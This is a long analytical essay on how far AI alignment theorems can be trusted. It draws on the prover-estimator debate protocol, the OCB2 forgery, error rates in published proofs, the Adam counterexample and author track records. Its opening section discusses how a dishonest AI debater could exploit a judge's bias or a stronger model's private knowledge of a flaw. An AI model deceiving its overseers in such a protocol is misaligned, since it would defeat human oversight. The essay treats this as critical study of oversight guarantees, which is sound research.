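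Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of their own paper, Barnes thought this requirement was a strong one. It excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She was impressed by the technical work but found the paper's title "a bit misleading", and did not think the result should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the difficulty had always been to let honest arguments win while dishonest ones lose, since ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is enough to stop the dishonest ones. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, asked her to elaborate, since he thought most people who knew about the problem should regard the new result as significant.

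The paper states this requirement openly and stresses that stability is needed for usefulness, not safety, because lying still brings no advantage without it. It also acknowledges a problem with its method for making arguments stable, which is to find many independent pieces of evidence for each claim and take a majority vote. If the evidence isn't independent, as when three newspapers copy the same press release, the vote can confirm something false, and the protocol can't check independence. A developer who uses voting to make the protocol more useful therefore also makes its safety depend on the assumption that the evidence is independent.

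The result also assumes that both debaters have access to the same heuristics, which the paper represents as a shared set of functions that both can call. This assumption is easy to miss because it is in a definition, and Irving was surprised to find that the word "heuristic" had not made it into the final text. Irving explained the assumption when a commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw in her argument is and Bob doesn't. The result would not hold if Alice were a stronger model than Bob, or just a very different one.

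Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as a tendency to believe claims that sound positive. Alice, who writes the claims, could exploit this bias. Irving agreed that it was a big issue. Debate is supposed to give the answer that people would reach if they could examine every branch of an argument, but biased people might still reach the wrong answer.

The constants deserve the same attention as the assumptions. The paper bounds the computation Bob needs by a formula that contains the factor 2^(2q), where q is the number of claims into which Alice breaks each question. The number q grows at least as fast as 8/ε. With an ε of 0.01 and the most favourable values for everything the formula leaves open, q is 800 and the factor is 2^1600, a number with 482 digits. "Comparable" is correct in the sense used in complexity theory, where q stays fixed while the questions get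 longer. The bound is an upper limit, so a trained Bob might need far less computation. But the theorem does not guarantee that a Bob anyone could build would be good enough, and an engineer could not learn this from the abstract alone.

None of these readers claimed to have found a mistake in the proof. The acknowledgements credit Lean, a proof assistant, with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions, which gave some protection against mistakes. The readers' objections concern what the theorem covers, and a developer who wanted to rely on it would have to answer all of them and also check the proof. Someone who only wants ideas for experiments needs to do much less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several features of the protocol that experimenters could try, such as asking Bob to express reasonable uncertainty instead of locating the mistake, and these are worth trying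 even if the theorem needs correcting.

### How OCB2 failed

Cryptographers have more experience than alignment researchers with guarantees that opponents try to break. OCB2 is an encryption method designed to stop outsiders from reading messages or altering them unnoticed. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof of security, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge messages that the receiver would accept as genuine.

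OCB2 splits a message into blocks and combines each one with a secret number, called a mask, that depends on the block's position. It applies the mask both before and after enciphering each block except the last, where it applies the mask only before. The security proof relied on a general result that a scheme can safely use both methods if it never uses the same mask for both. An honest sender always meets this condition, because every message has new masks. But an attacker can turn a genuine two-block message into a one-block message with the same masks. The first block is then also the last, so the receiver applies its mask only before enciphering, whereas the sender applied it before and after. The attacker can work out a forgery that passes the receiver's test by choosing the original message carefully. Other cryptographers soon extended the attack to reading messages.

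Ordinary use would never have exposed the mistake, because ordinary senders do not trigger it. The referees and the standards committee did not find it either. Applying the mask after enciphering the last block too was a small change that saved the theorem, but it did not help anyone who had already relied on the broken version. Rogaway's earlier and later versions of the method were not vulnerable to the attack.

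A guarantee that people will rely on therefore needs an outsider to read the proof line by line, and preferably a second proof or a formalization. Someone should also try to break the method, starting with inputs that no honest user would produce, and someone has to confirm that each assumption holds where people will use the method.

### Motivating sketches

Wentworth's early work on natural abstractions, the theory from which natural latents developed, consisted largely of motivating sketches. In 2023, three researchers who had turned two of his proof sketches into full proofs criticised him for imprecision. Wentworth replied that formality is worth adding only when it is the right formality. His theorems described the limit of infinite distance, but he agreed with his critics that useful concepts apply at finite distances. For example, a gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet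 away, though not to anyone in another galaxy. He expected the right theory to use finite approximations, which he did not yet know how to handle, so he wrote his proofs only in as much detail as he thought would carry over to that theory. He added that academics often supply full proofs to make their work defensible, which is a different aim from finding out what is true.

The critics accepted much of this. They had done work for the sake of defensibility themselves, and agreed that an obsession with precision can lead researchers to the wrong questions. But they thought this was avoidable, and that more precision would lead to useful, true results sooner. They also described the opposite danger, that people keep thinking about important problems and never produce a concrete result that anyone can use. They had not realised that Wentworth saw his theorems as provisional, because his posts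 had suggested that most of the theoretical work was done. Wentworth conceded that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

Wentworth is right that writing out forty pages of lemmas would have been a waste for a theorem he intended to replace. But his critics are right that he should say which claims have a proof, which have an outline of one and which are hunches. This takes little effort, and a reader can't decide what to build on without it. Wentworth came to think that the proof of one result he was counting on was wrong, and he put the chance that the result itself was false at 80%. A further step in his programme depended on that result. This set back the people working on the theory, but nobody had built a safety measure on the result.

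When a motivating sketch contains an error, some researchers usually lose time, but they are likely to find the error themselves when they try to fill in the details. If the result fails as stated but a nearby version holds, the research can usually continue, because a sketch is meant to suggest a direction. A casual reading and an hour looking for an easy counterexample are enough for someone deciding whether to spend a few weeks on the idea, but someone planning to spend several years on it should check the central step line by line.

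### From sketch to guarantee

People can start using a result for a new purpose without anyone checking it again. Suppose a researcher posts an outline of a proof that different minds will share certain concepts, given infinitely many variables and some conditions that may need adjusting. A survey has no room for the conditions and mentions only that the researcher "shows" that minds share concepts. Two years later, an engineer cites the survey to support a claim that a monitoring tool reads an AI system's concepts correctly. None of them has lied, but people now rely on the outline as a guarantee when it has been checked only as much as an outline needs.

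Authors can overstate their own results. Wentworth once said it was basically proven that the world has simple summaries at large distances. When critics pointed out that the theorems did not address whether the summaries were simple, he replied that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. The word "avoiding" in the debate paper's title is a milder example, since the abstract describes only mitigating the problem, under certain stability assumptions. Barnes believed the authors were going to change the title.

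Anyone who cites a theorem can prevent this by asking what their own argument needs from it. They can't infer that from the original author's purpose or from how many papers have since cited the theorem. An engineer who needs a guarantee has to check the original statement and proof as if nobody had done so before.

| Role | Cost of a hidden error | Whether a small repair saves the result | Enough checking |
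|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility result | Researchers abandon a method that would have worked, and may never find out | Yes, if it changes only a constant or a rate. Often not, if it adds an assumption | To take advice from it: find the assumption that makes the goal unreachable. To end a line of research: a re-proof by an outsider, and some continued search for a method that refutes it |
| Guarantee | People rely on a method that fails, perhaps only when an opponent or a trained system exploits it | It may save the theorem, but not those who have already relied on it | A line-by-line reading by an outsider, preferably with a re-proof or formalization, as well as attempts to break the method and a check of every assumption and constant |
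| Motivating sketch | Some researchers lose weeks or months | Usually | A casual reading and a search for easy counterexamples. Before years of work: a line-by-line reading of the central step |

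## How often published proofs turn out to be wrong

How much checking a theorem needs also depends on how likely it is to be wrong before anyone has checked it. A natural first estimate is the base rate, the share of comparable proofs that turn out to be wrong. Nobody has measured this rate for alignment theorems, so an estimate has to come from neighbouring fields, mainly pure mathematics and machine learning.

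A wrong proof may be a flawed proof of a true theorem or a purported proof of a false one. Gwern Branwen's compilation, *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*, has examples of both. David Hilbert found previously unnoticed errors in Euclid's proofs, but Euclid's theorems were still true. In Retraction Watch's *Retractions aren't enough* (2016), a statistician reports that someone mailed him a counterexample to one of his theorems several years after he published it.

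Branwen suspects that broken proofs of true theorems are the more common case, and cites Ralph Boas, a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*. According to the mathematician Richard Hamming, Boas thought that most new results were true but that about half the proofs were wrong. This is a secondhand report of one man's impression, not based on a count. The Shape of Code's *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs?* (2013) reports that a search for any collection of data on errors in proofs found none.

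### Counts in pure mathematics

In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport counted the serious errors reported in George Bergman's reviews of 84 papers. Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote the reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, which covers articles that journals have already published. Unlike most reviewers, he read the papers carefully. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews reported a serious error, meaning a false statement that the author had believed and could not easily correct. Eleven of those papers, about 13% of the 84, contained a false result. The other 17, about 20%, contained a broken proof whose conclusion may well be true.

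All 84 papers were in Bergman's own field, ring theory, and nobody picked them at random. Even a random sample of this size would be compatible with a rate of false results anywhere from about 7% to 22%. Lamport also had to guess what each author had believed. He was reassured that his count of errors for the first 51 reviews matched the count he had made some 25 years earlier. But he also says that he couldn't decide about one review and classified it to match the earlier count, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

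Lamport and others have misquoted this figure. For about ten years, he told audiences that a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologised and explained that he should have said "incorrect proofs or theorems". His wording made false theorems seem about two and a half times as common as they were in Bergman's reviews.

Counting published corrections gives a much lower figure, mostly because few people publish corrections. Joseph Grcar counted them for mathematics journals in 2013 and, as Lamport notes, said that authors report few errors this way. The statistician with the mailed counterexample had corrected two of his articles, about 0.5% of his output by his estimate. He also thought that only a tiny fraction of the papers that are simply wrong are retracted.

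A newer source of evidence is formalization, which requires every assumption to be stated. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translates the main theorems of 50 papers from that journal, one of the best in mathematics, into the language of the proof assistant Lean. In seven of the 50 papers, a theorem was false as written because an assumption was missing. For instance, one theorem bounds a positive quantity by a constant times the logarithm of a whole number, which fails when the whole number is 1 because its logarithm is 0. Nearly all of the missing assumptions were as trivial as this one, and no expert would have been misled.

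The 14% rate is therefore close to Lamport's 13%, but it measures much milder problems. By October 2026, outside teams had submitted valid formal proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected statements, and nobody had reported that any of the other ten was false. This is good evidence that main theorems in the *Annals* are usually true after minor corrections. It is weaker evidence that the published proofs were sound, since a formal proof may take a different route. The sample also favours theorems that are easy to state in Lean.

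Even the best journals sometimes publish theorems whose proofs turn out to be wrong. *Proof errors*, a list kept by the cryptographer Bernstein, includes withdrawn theorems from the *Annals* and *Inventiones Mathematicae*. Semyon Alesker, who withdrew one of them in 2007, wrote "We do not know if Theorem A is true", which is often the case after someone finds a gap in a proof. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published counterexamples to more than 30 claims about the classification of finite simple groups. Bernstein's list can't give an error rate because it doesn't count the sound papers, and Brent's *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), which includes errors from his own papers, has the same limitation. One entry in Bernstein's list comes close to giving a rate, as Alonso Castillo-Ramirez alludes to errors in four out of "a few dozen" papers, or very roughly one in ten.

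### Errors found during formalization

Formalizing famous theorems has exposed few serious errors. In a 2014 message titled *formal proofs /query*, Timothy Chow asked whether anyone formalizing an accepted proof had ever found a major error that nobody could fix. He thought it unlikely, because so many conditions would have to hold at once. Chow (2020), in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, recalled that there had seemed to be no convincing examples of significant errors in 2014, and pointed to two more recent ones. But people have mostly formalized theorems that many experts had already studied, whereas few experts have studied alignment theorems.

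Software that uses language models to write Lean has made it practical to examine less famous papers. In *KAPPA*, She and Wang (2026) ran such a system on the uncorrected versions of three published statistics papers, and it found the known error in each. In one paper, on a method for drawing random samples, a corollary was supposed to follow directly from a theorem, but one of the theorem's conditions fails for part of the family that the corollary covers. Its authors posted a correction seven years later. Two of the three corrections repair the proof of a true theorem, and the third corrects a false statement. She and Wang chose the papers because they had errors, so the results don't show how common errors are.

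Other projects have similar limits. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a genuine gap in one published proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), on a celebrated result in quantum complexity theory, lists 25 suspected discrepancies between the paper and its formal version. Some required corrections to the paper, such as adding a missing condition or weakening an error bound, but others were only slips in the formalization. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) states that most gaps in theoretical papers don't affect the main conclusions. That fits the other evidence, but the system had been tried on only three papers, all by its own developers.

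### The convergence proof for Adam

Machine-learning theory is closer to alignment than ring theory is, and its best-known false theorem concerns Adam, one of the most popular methods for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. The gradient for each parameter is the slope of the error, which indicates the direction to step. Adam keeps one running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how quickly older gradients lose weight in these averages.

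When Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014, they included a theorem about a simplified problem in which a learner repeatedly picks a point and then finds out its loss. Regret is the extra loss compared with always picking the best single point. According to the theorem, Adam's average regret per round shrinks to zero.

Reddi and colleagues published a counterexample in 2018, and it also appears in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019). In its simplest version, the learner picks a number x between -1 and 1. The loss is 3x in the first round and -x in each of the next two, and the cycle then repeats. The losses in each cycle add up to x, so the best choice is -1.

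Suppose β₁ is 0, so that Adam uses only the latest gradient, and β₂ is 0.1. In the first round Adam steps towards -1, but the steep slope increases the number Adam divides the gradient by, so the step is only 1.05 units long. (A unit is the basic step size, which shrinks slowly over time.) In the next two rounds the steep slope has much less effect on that number, and Adam takes steps of 0.76 and 0.97 units in the wrong direction, which more than undo the first. Adam therefore drifts to x = 1, the worst point available, and from then on loses 2 in every cycle compared with the best choice, as anyone can confirm with a pocket calculator.

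Other readers, including Sebastian Bock and Josef Goppold, who were each writing a master's thesis, had found mistakes in the proof without refuting the theorem. *An improvement of the convergence proof of the ADAM-Optimizer* (Bock, Goppold and Weiß, 2018) repaired parts of the argument and stated one conjecture that would complete it if true. *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer* (Akrout and Tweed, 2021) then showed that the conjecture was false and proved a modified version for use in other analyses.

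Adam remained popular, and later theorems partly explain why. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) points out that Reddi and colleagues chose a different problem for each choice of settings, whereas an engineer can adjust the settings to the problem. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) gives conditions on the settings under which Adam does converge, though in general only to the neighbourhood of a solution. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) proves that for every choice of settings there is some problem, with slopes no steeper than 3, on which average regret does not shrink to zero. These results are compatible, because every setting can fail on some problem while each problem an engineer cares about still has a setting that works. The original theorem made a stronger claim than that, and anyone who had relied on it as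 a guarantee would have been wrong.

### Audits by language models

One famous failure is little evidence of how often machine-learning theorems fail. In the largest attempt at a count, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading refereed venues. The system flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. Most of the mistakes were minor, but it flagged a potentially substantive one, which might change a result or seriously confuse a reader, in 27% of the papers (24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers).

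The researchers checked 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, so about 17% were false alarms. Some arose because the software had misread a page, in one case by dropping a square root. To measure what the system missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. It found 60% of these overall and 67% of the mathematical ones. False alarms make the 27% too high and missed mistakes make it too low, and the study doesn't give enough information to tell which effect is larger.

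Substantive mistakes also include much more than false theorems. One example is a dataset reported as a hundred times larger than it was. Another is a proof with two incorrect equalities, which the system corrected by replacing one equals sign with "at most" and adding a missing absolute value to the other line.

But some of the mistakes invalidated the results. One ICLR paper claimed that, under certain conditions, a neural network gives every graph a different summary. The summary pools numbers from all the network's layers without recording which layer each came from. A human reviewer built two graphs, each with two unconnected points. In one graph, the points start with the values 0 and 2, which the next layer turns into 1 and 3. In the other, they start with 1 and 3, which become 0 and 2. Both summaries contain 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the theorem is false. In another paper, a single misuse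 of probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. An alignment researcher would most like to know how many of the 2,500 papers had false theorems, but Bianchi and colleagues do not report that number.

*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025), an audit of pure mathematics, reports error rates for five fields, from 3.6% of papers in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview. These figures deserve little weight. Rivin gives no false-alarm rate and describes no systematic check by humans. He puts the number of papers at over 37,000 in one place and over 65,000 in another, and the error rate in category theory at both 0% and 6.1%. The abstract page lists the rate for geometric topology as 6.5%, not 3.6%. The audit system also produced a supposed refutation of Euler using a sequence that begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7. The refutation relies on the gaps between terms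 growing without limit, but they never exceed 2.

AI reviewing systems vary widely in how many errors they miss. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 180 errors planted in machine-learning papers. Two systems built on freely available models caught less than 3% of them, while the three best systems caught between 57% and 73% of even the subtlest errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, of which the best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Seven errors were missed by every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information from the paper. If the same holds for mathematics, missing assumptions may be especially hard for these systems to notice. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

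Natural errors can be subtler than planted ones. Several independent AI reviews of the proofs in *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) all missed gaps that emerged within two days when the author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize the proofs. The model then repaired the gaps. A language model's failure to find errors is therefore some evidence that a proof is correct, but far from a guarantee.

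### From these figures to alignment theorems

Most of the papers in these counts had passed refereeing, so their errors are the ones that referees missed. Forum posts are not refereed. Nobody knows what share of false theorems referees catch, but if they caught half and authors then corrected them, a rate of 13% after refereeing would mean 26% before it. Many alignment theorems also have few readers and depend on other forum results. In Bergman's first 51 reviews, eight papers had false results, two of them because they relied on other papers that he had found to be wrong.

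Many alignment proofs are short and use only elementary mathematics. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of a proof has a 1% chance of containing a serious error. A 10-step proof then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 50-step proof about 39%. The one-line proof that any reward function fits any behaviour is less likely to be wrong than nearly any proof in ring theory. The long infra-Bayesian proof posts are probably more likely to contain a serious error than a typical journal article.

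The counts also mostly cover papers, while a user usually cares about a single theorem. A paper with five theorems has more chances to contain an error than any one of those theorems, though a main theorem usually depends on the lemmas before it.

The alignment literature's own record doesn't settle the matter either. Somebody checked the resampling theorem and found that it is false, but a theorem that nobody has checked will have no known errors whether or not it is true.

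If no outsider has checked an alignment theorem, a defensible starting estimate is a 15% chance that the statement is false in a way that matters, with a range of 5% to 25%. The chance of any serious error, whether a false statement of this kind or a broken proof of a true one, is about a third, with a range of 20% to 50%. Short elementary proofs belong near the bottom of each range, and long proofs in unfamiliar notation belong near the top. Both ranges exclude trivial slips like those found in the *Annals*, which may affect roughly another one in seven theorems.

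These ranges are judgements, and they depend heavily on 84 papers that one careful person happened to review. Someone who thinks ring theory is a poor guide could reasonably start with a 3% or 35% chance that a theorem's statement is false. Paying outsiders to check a random sample of alignment theorems would help, but the sample would have to be large. If they checked 30 and found 4 false, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

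## What an author's track record tells about a new theorem

The 15% starting estimate is for readers who know nothing about a theorem's author. Most authors have proved other theorems, and readers can raise or lower the estimate depending on how well those have held up.

### What to count

The most useful part of an author's track record is how many of their earlier theorems outsiders have checked and how many of those failed. Both numbers matter because an author with thirty theorems and no known errors may have had no careful readers.

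As a rough method, you can treat the starting estimate of 15% as if it came from earlier theorems by the same author, say 20 checked theorems of which 3 were false. If outsiders have also checked ten of the author's actual theorems and all ten held up, the total is 3 false out of 30, and the estimate falls to 10%. If three of the ten were false, the total is 6 out of 30, and the estimate rises to 20%. Unchecked theorems don't change the estimate, however many there are. Most alignment researchers probably have fewer than ten theorems that outsiders have checked thoroughly, so a record seldom justifies a big adjustment.

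How the author responded to past failures also matters. If the author could repair most of the theorems that failed, the ideas behind them were probably sound. If the author concedes errors quickly, the public hears about them soon after someone finds them, so a lack of known errors is stronger evidence that a theorem is correct. An author who publishes the limits of their own results has evidently been looking for them.

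General reputation is a poor substitute for these details. Researchers earn it through prizes, jobs, popular essays and important discoveries, and readers extend it to work nobody has examined.

### Wentworth and Lorell

One of the best things in Wentworth and Lorell's record is a counterexample they published to a claim they had hoped to prove. Their main theorem about natural latents assumes that two agents make exactly the same predictions about what they observe, even if they explain it with different hidden quantities. Real agents never agree exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that when two agents' predictions are close, their natural latents contain nearly the same information. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) presents the counterexample.

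In a hypothetical example, a cable carries a message of a million random bits. The output is identical to the input if the cable works and unrelated noise if it is broken. One agent is almost sure that the cable works and another is almost sure that it is broken, with each giving the opposite possibility a probability of 2^-50, or about one in a quadrillion.

Wentworth and Lorell used KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged under the first. In this case the divergence is only about 50 bits in either direction. To see why, suppose the cable works and the doubtful agent compares the input with the output one bit at a time. Each match doubles the odds that the cable works, so after 50 matches the agent considers the two possibilities equally likely.

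However, the agents' natural latents are very different. For the agent who trusts the cable, the message is a natural latent, because it can be read from either end of the cable and accounts for everything the ends have in common. For the other agent, the two ends have almost nothing in common, so a latent with no information is natural. Both latents fit the definition to within about a billionth of a bit, yet the first contains a million bits more than the second.

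The counterexample refuted something Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to prove, so it does not count as the failure of an earlier theorem. They listed several ways to proceed and soon added a partial repair. One latent, built by redrawing each variable at random given all the others, does stay similar when the predictions are similar. They called their bound mediocre because it weakens as the number of variables grows. Some commenters doubted that the original behaviour was a problem. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how a neuroscientist divides up the brain, although it contains very little information compared with the brain.

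They also admit mistakes quickly. In 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them that their resampling theorem was false. About two weeks later, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* publicly acknowledged the error and offered a replacement.

Wentworth's record on interpretation is weaker. Nate Soares, who had worked on similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied Wentworth's earlier research and questioned him about it throughout a journey of about 36 hours. In a 2023 review, Soares wrote that he found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely.

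One of his examples was Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market will turn down certain gains. Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, followed by the same deal with the roles reversed. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, although accepting both would have made each $2 richer. Soares answered that capable traders would take both deals and split the gains, or sign a contract before they knew who would gain from each deal. Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation.

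Soares did not particularly doubt the truth of one of Wentworth's theorems, about the information that distant parts of a system share. But he agreed with the critics who had filled in Wentworth's proof sketches, who objected that the theorem covers only the infinite case, whereas the world has finitely many windows. Another theorem assumes that a short summary of the data exists and derives the mathematical form that the data's distribution must have. Soares objected that the existence of short summaries was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a "great big gap" and that he had not been paying enough attention to it.

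Soares never finished working through the mathematics, and the complaints in his review are mostly about what Wentworth took the theorems to show. Some of his complaints do not apply to the newer work. The cable example involves only two variables, and its errors are explicit numbers.

Someone who wants to rely on a new theorem by Wentworth and Lorell should therefore adjust their confidence in the statement and in the interpretation separately. If, for example, outsiders had thoroughly checked four of their theorems and only the resampling theorem had failed, the method above would give 4 false out of 24, or about 17%, hardly different from the starting estimate. Soares's review is a reason to be much more cautious about any informal summary of what the theorem means for AI.

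### Kosoy and Appel

Kosoy and Appel published their early work on LessWrong without peer review. At least three of their more recent papers have passed peer review at journals and conferences in learning theory, the mathematical study of how systems learn from data.

Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options such as slot machines. Usually in this problem, each machine has fixed odds that the learner has to discover. In Kosoy's version, each machine has a set of possible odds, and an opponent can choose different odds from that set in every round. She measures the learner's regret, which is how far it falls short of a learner that knows the sets but not the opponent's choices. For a large class of these problems, she shows that regret need not grow faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so playing a hundred times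 as long multiplies it by only about ten. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received the paper in November 2024 and published it in July 2025, after a revision.

The other two papers appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), a leading venue in the field. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the approach to a much wider range of decision problems. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) shows how fast mistakes accumulate for a learner that may give several answers at once.

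These authors also publish the limits of their results. Appel and Kosoy state in their abstract that their upper and lower bounds do not match, and that they have not addressed how much computation their method needs. Kosoy and Pathak address computation for the slot-machine problem in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, a preprint from October 2026. They describe a special case in which a learner can keep its regret low with a manageable amount of computation, and prove that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for them very probably does not exist.

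This is a better record than the forum posts alone. Learning theorists have studied regret for decades, so referees had fewer new concepts to learn than readers of the posts did. But the 2025 COLT paper is 83 pages long. Roughly the first 13 explain the results, and nearly all the rest are proofs, which the referees may only have skimmed.

The record also doesn't apply fully to the 2020 proof posts. The refereed papers on bandits and decision making describe the learner's uncertainty with convex sets of probability distributions, a standard object in mathematics, whereas the posts rely on sa-measures and other objects their authors invented. Referees of the newer papers had no reason to read the older proofs. The work was also divided differently, since Appel wrote out the proofs in 2020 but Kosoy alone wrote two of the refereed papers. The most relevant evidence about the 2020 proofs is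 therefore the one refereed paper that Appel co-wrote, and a single paper can't change the estimate much.

### Voevodsky

Vladimir Voevodsky won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. In the early 1990s, he and Mikhail Kapranov had published a theorem that says, roughly, that certain algebraic structures called ∞-groupoids capture everything about a shape that survives bending and stretching. In October 1998, Carlos Simpson posted a preprint arguing that the theorem could not be true.

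In his 2014 lecture *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky recalled that he remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. He gave two reasons why the question stayed unresolved for so long. Simpson had a counterexample but could not find the mistake in their proof, so it was unclear who was wrong. Mathematicians also depend on mutual trust based on reputation, and by 1998 he and Kapranov both had strong reputations. Other researchers doubted the theorem enough to stop using it, but nobody came forward to challenge Voevodsky and Kapranov.

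Simpson's difficulty shows why a counterexample and a line-by-line reading work best together. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky still says only that the theorem is false and that the error "probably lies" in the proof of one lemma. The case is also a warning to anyone outside a field, because specialists knew to avoid the theorem, but a newcomer who looked it up in the journal would have found a result by two respected mathematicians and no correction. Asking a specialist "Would you build on this?" might have revealed more than asking whether anyone had refuted it.

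Voevodsky discovered another error much sooner, in a paper he wrote in 1992 and 1993. The paper became part of the foundations of his field, and several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed that a key lemma was false. He found the mistake in 1999 or 2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky then proved a weaker lemma that was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

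His explanation was that readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author, it is hard to check, and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. This fairly describes many alignment theorems, at least for people who already admire their authors.

Nautilus magazine reported two errors in about 60 papers by Voevodsky. That rate, about 3%, is not comparable to the 13% in Bergman's reviews, because it includes only errors that came to light, and participants in repeated seminars had missed one of them.

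Voevodsky's lecture also describes how Andrei Suslin found a mistake in a groundbreaking 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch, a prominent mathematician, soon after it appeared. The repair replaced one paragraph with 30 pages and relied on an older result by Mark Spivakovsky. At about the same time, Spivakovsky announced a proof of a famous conjecture, and people believed the proof for several years before somebody found a mistake in it. Mathematicians eventually accepted the repair of Bloch's paper, so anyone who had dismissed all of Spivakovsky's work because of the failed proof would have rejected a sound theorem.

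### When trust replaces checking

Mathematicians have to rely on results they haven't checked themselves. A proof may depend on dozens of earlier theorems, and re-proving them all would leave little time for new work. This trust is often reasonable, because an author usually understands a proof better than its readers and has a reputation to lose. Many strategists and funders can't follow the proofs of alignment theorems at all, so they have to trust either the author or someone they ask to check.

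A theorem by an author with a good reputation is less likely to contain an error, but people are also less likely to look for one. Suppose 5% of a famous author's theorems are false, compared with 10% of a newcomer's. Specialists are suspicious of the newcomer and find 80% of the newcomer's false theorems within five years, but only 10% of the famous author's. If each has published 1,000 theorems, 45 of the famous author's are false but undetected after five years, compared with 20 of the newcomer's. A theorem that has gone five years without a reported error therefore has a 4.5% chance of being false if it is by the famous author, and about a 2.2% chance if it is by the newcomer.

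The newcomer earns more trust only because specialists read the work. In alignment, specialists often read neither author's proofs closely, and then five years without a reported error add almost no evidence. Before crediting an author for a long period without known errors, a reader should find out who has been checking. When there is money for only a few careful checks, it should not automatically go to the least-known authors, because a respected author's theorem may have had just as little scrutiny and many more people may be relying on it.

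## When later use by other researchers counts as a check

If many later papers use a theorem, readers tend to assume that somebody has checked it. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the later authors did with the theorem, and especially on whether they would have got stuck if it had been false. These are the main kinds of reuse, from weakest to strongest:

| Kind of reuse | What the later author must work through | What it could expose |
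|---|---|---|
| Citation | The title, and perhaps the abstract | Almost nothing |
| Restatement in a survey | The definitions and the statement | Ambiguous terms, and sometimes a missing assumption |
| Application to a new case | The assumptions, and what the theorem predicts in that case | A false statement, if it fails in that case and the author can tell |
| Extension that needs the proof's internal steps | Every step that the extension changes | A broken step, unless the extension leaves that step alone |
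| Re-proof from scratch | The whole argument | A false statement, nearly always |

An author can cite a false theorem as easily as a true one. Restating a theorem in a survey is slightly harder than citing it, because the writer has to work out what each term means, but surveys usually leave out the proofs and often some of the assumptions.

Applying a theorem to a new case tests it only if the researcher has another way to find out whether the conclusion holds. An engineer who uses a theorem to predict how a system will behave, for example, might discover an error by measuring what the system does. Even then, a false theorem may work in the cases people try. Several groups of mathematicians used the paper in which Voevodsky later found a false lemma, but a weaker lemma turned out to be enough for all their applications.

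A researcher who wants to drop an assumption or tighten a bound has to check whether each step of the proof still holds after the change, which is close to checking whether it was right originally. Two researchers found the error in the resampling theorem this way, while trying to improve the proof. But many papers that claim to build on a theorem use only its conclusion, so they count as applications rather than checks, however much new mathematics they contain.

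### The Telephone theorem

Wentworth published *The Telephone Theorem* on LessWrong in August 2021. It is about the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player hears only the previous one and can infer something about the original message. According to the theorem, neighbouring players far enough down the line have almost identical beliefs about the original.

The proof relies on the fact that information about the original can only shrink as the message travels. It can't shrink below zero, so the losses must eventually become tiny. If the message loses almost no information between two players, their beliefs must nearly match.

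Turning this into a proof takes more work. Leon Lang first wrote out the case with finitely many possible messages, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. In two footnotes, he addresses points that a casual reader would probably have passed over. He spells out a step that he had not found obvious, and he flags a substitution that he thinks is valid but does not prove.

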